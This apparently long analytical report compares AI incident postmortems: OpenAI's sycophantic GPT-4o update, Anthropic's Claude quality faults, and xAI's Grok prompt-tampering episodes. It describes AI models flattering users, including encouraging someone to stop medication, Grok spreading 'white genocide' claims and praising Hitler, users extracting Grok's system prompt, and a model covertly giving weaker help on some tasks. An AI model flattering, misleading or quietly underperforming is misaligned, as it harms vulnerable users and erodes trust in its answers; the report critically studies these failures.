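The example also illustrates OpenAI's claim that each change had looked beneficial by itself. With an approval weight of 25%, the critical answer wins. If an unrelated change adds 0.3 points to the flattering answer, the critical answer still wins by 8 to 6.3 without the approval signal, but with both changes in place the flattering answer wins by 7.05 to 7. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have seen no problem.

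OpenAI also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It also listed fresher data among the changes but did not explain how that might make a model more flattering.

Independent research supports the general mechanism. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, a rival AI company, agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for the effect: training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest reward.

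But most sycophancy may not start with user feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the models had reached at least 92% of their later score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

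This doesn't refute OpenAI, which was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the one before it. None of the three models was GPT-4o, and OpenAI used ratings from its own customers. Still, the finding suggests that the example answers used earlier in training are worth checking, and OpenAI did not say whether those had changed in April. Yang and colleagues also point out that blaming preferences tends to treat users as the source of the problem, when developers choose the training data and benefit from the extra engagement. In this case, OpenAI chose to add the approval signal and decided how much weight to give it.

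### The testers who felt something was off

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to test the model's personality and its ability in subjects such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on subjects like suicide and health. In-house experts talked to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

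The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems. In the LessWrong forum post *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concluded that the company "hadn't run the right tests". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

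The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update trained the model partly to win users' approval and the test then measured that approval. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. CrowdStrike's earlier successful releases had given false confidence in much the same way.

Only the in-house experts noticed a problem. By OpenAI's account, some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a subjective impression justified holding back an update with good metrics, and it released the update.

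OpenAI explained that decision more fully than CrowdStrike, which never said why it sent its pattern files to every customer at once. OpenAI's account describes an organisational cause, a preference for numbers over expert judgement, and lets a reader see how reasonable people might have made the mistake. Willison thought the account resembled a good outage postmortem and that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the vibe checks.

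### What OpenAI promised and what it left out

On 2 May OpenAI committed itself to several changes in how it releases models:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
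- Some updates would first go through an "alpha" phase with users who had volunteered to give feedback.
- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check better whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its April post, OpenAI had also promised users a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's behaviour, but the May account mentions neither.

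Neither post includes a measurement of sycophancy, so readers can't tell how much more flattering the withdrawn version was than the one before it, or how far the rollback reduced the problem. OpenAI also did not say what its primary reward signal measured, how much weight the new one had, or which of the combined changes mattered most. It called its explanation an "early assessment", which was fair after a week. But three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the rollback and the change of system prompt without adding anything about the causes.

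OpenAI's explanation attributes the decision to launch only to "we". Even under Google's rule against blaming individuals in postmortems, OpenAI could have said which role or committee approves an update and what threshold it applies. Georgetown Law asked for this information in July 2025, along with records of what OpenAI had known about sycophancy beforehand and an account of how it had informed the people who received the harmful replies. Someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged to stop taking medication would have needed to hear about the fault more urgently than readers of the company's blog.

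Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, had meanwhile written on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users, which fits the official account. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's posts mention the system prompt only as part of the remedy. The prompt may have been a minor factor, since OpenAI later wrote that prompts affect a model less than training does, but outsiders cannot confirm this. By the end of July, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

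### What the Times learned from employees

The fullest outside check, a newspaper investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, came seven months after the rollback. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It confirms the outline of the May account. Engineers found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked, and the company had favored good numbers over the testers' doubts.

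Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of the April candidate, which OpenAI staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to like this result. Its May account mentioned only "positive signals" from users and, in a general description of A/B tests, "usage patterns", which suggested to readers only that the company had trusted its users' preferences too much.

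The investigation conflicts with OpenAI's account on two points. Three employees said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI had said its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both statements could be literally true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. Even so, "slightly off" is a mild description of a fault that the team had apparently identified by name.

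The accounts also conflict over the remedy. OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced" answers, but the reporters described that version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, as sycophantic too. OpenAI had kept it because an older model would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The evidence here doesn't depend on anonymous sources, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The May account covers only one of those updates.

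After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It allowed for a metaphorical reading but replied that no evidence supported any human being a deity. A single question like this can catch absurd flattery, but it is a poor test for a model that agrees a bit too readily over weeks of conversation, so someone who tried ChatGPT briefly could easily have thought the problem was gone even if it wasn't.

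### Harm outside the four days

OpenAI set the scope of its own postmortem, which covered one update that lasted about four days. Altman and other executives had been receiving odd emails since March, before the update, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Someone who read only the postmortem would naturally assume that any harm had been limited to the four days of the update.

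Journalists can't establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway, and most had no demonstrated link to the withdrawn update. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before HH was released, and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a weakness that neither of its posts on sycophancy had mentioned.

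Experiments on ordinary decisions give less alarming results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after a chat with an AI. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's initial leaning. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted with the AI than if they had not. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The convergence probably occurred because even slanted advice contained useful information.

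In the same experiment, participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic, which casts some doubt on the idea that people simply want to be flattered. This result fits the complaints of April 2025 better than it fits OpenAI's A/B test. Neither finding is much evidence about lonely or delusional people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day, and the Times investigation was mostly about such people.

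The courts may eventually produce better evidence. On 14 October 2026 eight US states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and build dependency, but they still have to prove that intent. OpenAI's May account describes a mistake, and the Times reporting shows that the company valued return visits, but not that it planned to make people dependent.

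Many of the private suits in California state courts are now part of one coordinated proceeding. As in Delta's suit against CrowdStrike, discovery could uncover the messages and test results that Georgetown Law asked about, perhaps including the Slack channel, though they might not become public.

### Whether the promises held

OpenAI published its first sycophancy figures in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. While training GPT-5, OpenAI had scored answers in typical conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

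These results are good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, but they have limits. OpenAI compared the new model with that summer's GPT-4o, so the withdrawn version still has no published score. The live figures are relative, so readers don't know how often GPT-4o flattered people. And because OpenAI trained the new model against a sycophancy score, a low result could partly reflect which kinds of sycophancy the scoring system could detect.

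Outside researchers had confirmed some improvement by the autumn. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a significant improvement. In October OpenAI changed the default model again, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, by the company's own measure.

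Many users had become attached to GPT-4o and wanted it back, complaining that its successor had forgotten their rapport, and Altman soon restored it for paying customers, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In mid-October he announced a version that could behave more like GPT-4o. Users could now choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", which fulfilled the promise from the April post. But the pressure that had favoured HH remained. That month the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

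OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. The company now documents kinds of updates it once barely announced. *GPT-5.6* (2026), for example, is a safety report on the August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models. It has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. It also reports that one new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, scoring 0.901 compared with 0.967. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

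In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to block launches over such warnings even when A/B tests looked good. The August release didn't clearly break that promise, because OpenAI never said how large a drop would stop a launch, and this time the live test was used to check for bad responses instead of approval. But the section on these conversations gives no figures for the live test, so readers again have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the test's results outweighed a worrying one.

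Independent tests show that sycophancy persists, and not only in OpenAI's models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and newer GPT-6 Astra, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made them worse in conversations that called for some warmth. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in those conversations rose from 0.9% to 25.5%.

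*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which seem less sycophantic also tend to be less willing to change their answers when a reliable source gives them good reason to. A company could therefore improve its sycophancy score partly by making a model resist valid corrections. To judge whether OpenAI has fixed the 2025 problem, outsiders would need both its sycophancy results for current models and a measure of how well those models accept valid corrections.

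## Anthropic's reports on degraded Claude answers, 2025 and 2026

Screenshots from April 2025 clearly showed ChatGPT flattering people. Four months later, Anthropic's customers had a vaguer complaint, that its Claude models had got worse. Developers wrote that Claude made careless edits, contradicted itself and ignored its own plans. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a few bad sessions were weak evidence that the models had declined.

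Anthropic eventually confirmed that many of these customers had been right. It published a full report on 17 September 2025, and another on 23 April 2026 after a new round of complaints. Each time, it blamed three separate faults and denied making Claude worse on purpose. The denial is much harder for an outsider to check than the explanation of a bug.

### From the first notice to the first report

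The earliest fault began on 5 August 2025, though complaints accumulated mainly from late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025). Anthropic posted its first notice on 29 August. The company wrote that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August, according to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). It blamed a change to its inference stack, the software that runs a trained model to produce answers, and had rolled the change back for that model.

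On 9 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced two more faults, both already fixed. It wrote that one had affected "a small percentage" of requests to another model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a month. Three days later it promised a technical postmortem, which it published on 17 September.

The postmortem made the problem look bigger. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. "A small percentage" may have been accurate as an average over the month, but it gave customers little idea of how bad the last days of August had been. One reader pointed out that Anthropic did not say how many bad answers each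 of the affected Claude Code users received.

The August notice also described only part of a fault. The dates in the notice match those of the second fault in the postmortem, which kept corrupting Sonnet 4's answers until 2 September, four days after Anthropic told Opus users about the rollback.

### How the three faults worked

All three faults were in the systems that run the models. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers can reach it through Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

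The first fault concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account. Anthropic was preparing servers for a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). From 5 August its load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. Educative's *What went wrong with Claude?* (2025) explains that the models there were still in development and tuned for long documents, while most of the misdirected requests were short. On 29 August a routine change to the load balancer sent many more requests to those servers.

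A conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there, so one developer could have repeated problems while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing. By Anthropic's figures, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*, Anthropic corrected its own routing on 4 September but finished the repair on Vertex AI on 16 September and on Bedrock on 18 September, a day after the postmortem.

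The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English sentences and odd symbols broke code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The fault did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

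The third fault occurred after the model had correctly calculated its probabilities, when the software chose among the candidates. In this step, called top-k sampling, the software keeps the most likely candidates and picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the top candidates. On TPUs, the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes mistranslated that method, and the most likely candidate was dropped from the list.

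Suppose Claude has written "The capital of Australia is" and has four candidates for the next word. The probabilities here are invented.

| Candidate | Normal chance | Chance after the top candidate is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 80% | 0% |
| Sydney | 12% | 60% |
| Melbourne | 5% | 25% |
| a (as in "a planned city") | 3% | 15% |

The remaining three candidates share the probability that belonged to Canberra. The chance of naming the wrong city rises from 17% to 85%, although the model calculated the same probabilities as before. The same fault would do no harm at some other points in a sentence. If the candidates were "big" at 40%, "large" at 38% and "huge" at 22%, losing "big" would only make the other two more likely, and no reader would notice.

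The compiler made the mistake only under some conditions, which depended on details such as how many requests the chip was handling together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and Anthropic's notices also listed Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic fixed it by returning to the slower, exact method.

### Why Anthropic took so long to find them

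Anthropic's tests mostly looked normal. The company said they missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that writes one bad word can correct itself a sentence later and still pass the test. A developer who has to read and repair the work benefits less from that recovery.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often could not look at the answers people were complaining about. Privacy is a better reason for delay than most, but it also made the company depend on users for evidence.

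The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. A workaround had also hidden part of the third fault. Anthropic had added it in December 2024 after finding that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. This exposed the compiler's deeper error just as the other two faults were at their worst.

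Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, including on the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. It was responding to a specific software error, the compiler bug, mainly by promising better evaluations of the whole model. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that the published test for the bug only printed its results. He saw no sign of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code and report a failure when one misbehaves.

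Still, engineers outside Anthropic, including one at OpenAI, praised the report. Willison was "really glad" to see so much detail. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency". The code published with the report is its strongest evidence, because an outside engineer with access to a TPU could try to reproduce the compiler fault, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could try to reproduce the routing figures.

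### Three more faults in 2026

The complaints of spring 2026 were mainly about Claude Code, which reads, edits and runs code on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. Programs that called the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Reported effect |
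|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence in Anthropic's tests |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, faster use of customers' allowances |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Only the second of these was a bug in the ordinary sense. Effort is a setting for how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before reporting back (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly worse but much faster for most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. When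 users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic eventually changed the default back and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change was meant to make resuming an old session faster and cheaper. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, which gives the model a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic keeps recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store, to avoid processing the whole history again at every turn. After a long break the cache is empty, so the next request is expensive. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

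The code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude could see that it had changed a file but not why, and might well undo its own repair or investigate the same problem again. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

Stale sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case", were routine for some of its heaviest users. Willison (2026) reported having 11 open after closing dozens, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

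The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

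### Could the remedies of 2025 have caught these?

Anthropic's tests had detected a small loss of quality before the company changed the default, but it decided that the time saved was worth the loss. More sensitive tests would therefore not have prevented the change. OpenAI had made a similar mistake a year earlier, when it released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning.

Even a more sensitive evaluation would not have caught the bug that cleared old reasoning, because evaluations normally start a fresh session and work straight through, without the idle hour that triggered it. Anthropic also missed the bug in human and automated code reviews, unit tests and staff use. Two internal experiments hid the symptoms from its engineers, one by changing how the program displayed reasoning. The better feedback tools promised in 2025 were more relevant to this bug, and Anthropic credited users' reports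 with leading it to the faults, but it still needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

Anthropic's 2025 promises apply most directly to the length limits. The company had said it would use more sensitive evaluations, but it did not run one that could detect the drop before it released the change. Such an evaluation was either available or quick to arrange, since Anthropic found the problem within four days of the release. At the time of the release, it had been investigating complaints about quality since early March, which would have been a good reason to test any new change more widely than usual.

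Some evidence suggests that the remedies Anthropic promised in 2025 helped where it applied them. The company wrote that in 2026 it could "immediately confirm" that its API and inference layer were working normally, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find faults in that layer. But this is Anthropic's own statement, and the 2026 report does not mention the 2025 promises. Customers cannot tell whether the company carried them out and found them insufficient, or never extended them to Claude Code.

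As in Lorin Hochstein's thought experiment about CrowdStrike, Anthropic may have aimed its repairs at the previous incident. Its new commitments are more specific than the old ones. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and changes that might reduce intelligence will have a trial period and a staged deployment. These measures would probably have caught the length limits, and possibly the clearing bug. The effort decision would still have depended on how large a loss Anthropic was willing to accept.

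### What users could measure

The most ambitious outside check came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files in early April 2026. The files contained 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Laurenzo found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once, and that it stopped too early and needed more correction.

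Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for the careful analysis but disputed part of it. Anthropic had stopped showing Claude's reasoning by default in February, so files saved on a user's computer could omit reasoning that had taken place. That is a sound objection to estimates of how much Claude was thinking, but it doesn't explain why Claude was reading fewer files, because the logs still included tool calls. The analysis was also weaker because Claude had helped produce it and because most of the logs from January, when Claude had performed well, no longer existed.

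Laurenzo's analysis also estimated that the depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's April report. Cherny pointed to a setting introduced on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to think. In a later discussion, where he also posted as bcherny, a commenter understood him to be acknowledging a bug in which that setting gave too little reasoning to some tasks. The April report does not discuss the setting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the three causes, which seems fair for March but leaves the February decline unexplained.

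Benchmark trackers give Claude Code the same kind of test every day, so their results don't depend on one person's habits. Marginlab's tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day, and *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how large a change must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Tasks in the sample | Time needed | Smallest change that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.8% |
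| 350 | 1 week | 4.8% |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.3% |

The tracker would take most of a month to detect a 3% drop, so it would probably have missed the effect of the length limits, which were in place for four days. It would probably have missed the clearing bug too, unless its tasks included a long pause. A SWE-bench co-author suggested running 300 tasks from that widely used set of programming tests five or ten times a day, which would be far more sensitive but would need someone to fund it.

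Other figures from the spring of 2026 are harder to use. Dave Kennedy, the head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the security company Veracode found Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so the test provides almost no evidence of a decline.

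Complaints alone can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned habituation, in which people get used to a product that once amazed them and begin to notice its flaws. Habituation may explain some of the anger, but Anthropic's two reports show that it can't explain all of it.

### Delay and compensation

Anthropic published its 2025 report 43 days after the first fault began and its 2026 report 50 days after the default setting changed. CrowdStrike took five days to produce a preliminary review, but all its customers could see that something had crashed, whereas Anthropic first had to establish that there was a problem.

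That excuse no longer applied by 10 April 2026, when Anthropic fixed the clearing bug. On 14 April Nolan reported that the company had declined to answer Fortune's specific questions on the record. Two days later, when Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post in which Cherny told users they could change the effort setting themselves. Neither article mentions the bug, so customers who read them would have kept believing that the setting was the whole explanation. Some customers later said the company had "gaslit" them. Kennedy welcomed the report but said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

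Customers made similar complaints in 2025. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, a customer's blog post, objected that Anthropic had stayed silent for weeks while people paid up to $200 a month. The blogger asked for refunds and a public dashboard of coding scores, and suspected that Anthropic had spoken up only because Sam Altman of OpenAI had drawn attention to the complaints. Readers of the postmortem also complained that it offered no credits.

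In 2026 Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on the day it published its report. This was a reasonable remedy for people whose allowances had been used up by the clearing bug. It did nothing for anyone who had already cancelled, and it did not compensate users for the hours they spent repairing bad code. One developer who replied to Cherny had not known about the lower default until the results became bad, and estimated that about a day's work was lost.

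### Whether Anthropic reduced quality on purpose

A company short of computing power could save some by quietly serving a weaker version of its model at busy times, and many customers believed Anthropic was doing this. Anthropic responded in September 2025, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

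The faults of 2025 give the first statement some support, because a company trying to save money would be unlikely to put Thai characters into English sentences or send short questions to servers built for very long ones. But Anthropic had adopted the approximate sampling method because it was faster, and Todd Underwood, its head of reliability, wrote that the company had also had capacity problems for much of July and August. Faults that arise from cost-saving work can still be accidental, but the pressure to save may make them more frequent.

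In 2026 the connection was closer, because all three changes reduced the time or the number of tokens that Claude used. Cherny defended medium effort as a good point on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve". Anthropic said it cleared old reasoning to shorten waits and lower users' costs. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company mainly wanted to lower its own costs. Anthropic told Axios that the lower default effort had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power. A week later it told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Both statements can be true. Less reasoning saves the customer time and Anthropic computing power, so the change itself doesn't show which benefit mattered more.

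The 2026 statement is therefore hardest to defend on the change of default. Anthropic knowingly chose a setting that had scored slightly lower in its own tests. It can answer that the model was the same, that it announced the change, and that anyone using Claude Code could switch back. According to Nolan, people using the desktop version of Claude on the Pro plan could not switch back. The statement is defensible if "our models" means the trained models and not the product people pay for, but few customers would have read it that way.

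Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic deliberately weakened a model's answers. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed deep in a 319-page safety document that the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, after researchers protested, the company promised to make the restriction visible and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Because the restriction was meant to limit help with frontier AI development, it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 2025 statement about demand and server load, but it is an exception to the broader statement from April 2026.

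Outsiders could test part of the 2025 statement by sending Claude the same tasks at busy and quiet hours for several months. A clear difference would count against Anthropic, but finding none would rule out only large differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that such tests are difficult because customers usually see only the text of the answers, and a dishonest company could recognise test questions and send them to the better model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical methods for detecting a model compressed to save computing power. At the milder of two compression levels, none of the methods worked reliably on two of the three small models tested.

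Better evidence exists, and Anthropic holds nearly all of it. Its deployment records should show which model, chip and settings handled requests each hour, and an auditor could compare them with server load without reading anyone's conversations. The reasons for the March decision would be in internal messages and any figures its approvers saw. Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the technical causes "in full", but it has published neither kind of record.

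## xAI's statements on Grok's offensive posts

When the chatbot Grok fails, its developer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, usually publishes a few social media posts about it within days, whereas Anthropic's customers waited weeks for a long report. People on Musk's social network X can bring Grok into a conversation by tagging @grok. Its replies are public, so thousands of people may see a failure before xAI does. In 2025 xAI explained three such failures on X.

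| Date in 2025 | What Grok did | Time until the explanation | Cause xAI named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources that criticised Musk and Donald Trump | Same day as users' reports | An employee's change to the prompt | Change reversed |
| 14 May | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies | About a day and a half | An "unauthorized modification" of the prompt | Published prompts, stricter review, monitoring at all hours |
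| 7–8 July | Praised Hitler | About four days | An update that revived old instructions | Old code removed, more testing, new prompt published |

### The employee and the unauthorised change

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation on X and got it to print its system prompt. The prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and its head of engineering, confirmed this on 23 February, the day the reports spread, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

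Babuschkin wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, also quotes his assurance that Musk was not involved. Google's blameless rule is meant to prevent this kind of explanation. Babuschkin did not name the employee, but colleagues could probably work out who it was, and the remark about OpenAI did not explain how the change got through.

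Babuschkin gave a more useful detail elsewhere when he said, according to eWeek, that code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI had a review step and it failed. He did not promise to improve it. He said "the system is working as it should" because users had read the prompt and xAI had reversed the change at once. That made the public the last check on Grok's instructions, after they had gone live.

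Less than three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours Grok answered questions about baseball salaries and health insurance with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. xAI ignored reporters for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on 15 May it posted that an "unauthorized modification" had violated company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

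This time xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It admitted that someone had circumvented the existing review, but it didn't explain how, release the text of the change, or identify who had made it.

Many people suspected that Musk, who often posts about violence against white South Africans, made the change, but no public evidence shows that he did. xAI dated the change to the minute, so it could presumably find out whose account made it. It could then have said whether that person was a junior engineer or an executive without naming anyone. The person's position affects which remedy would work, because a rule that stops a junior engineer may not stop the company's owner.

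### Could old instructions explain the July posts?

On 8 July Grok posted attacks on people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with them and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that it then described approvingly how Hitler would use camps.

xAI's explanation changed twice in four days. On 8 July, xAI promised on the Grok account to "update the model where training could be improved", which suggested a fault in the model. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday 11 July, xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that was "independent of the underlying language model" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

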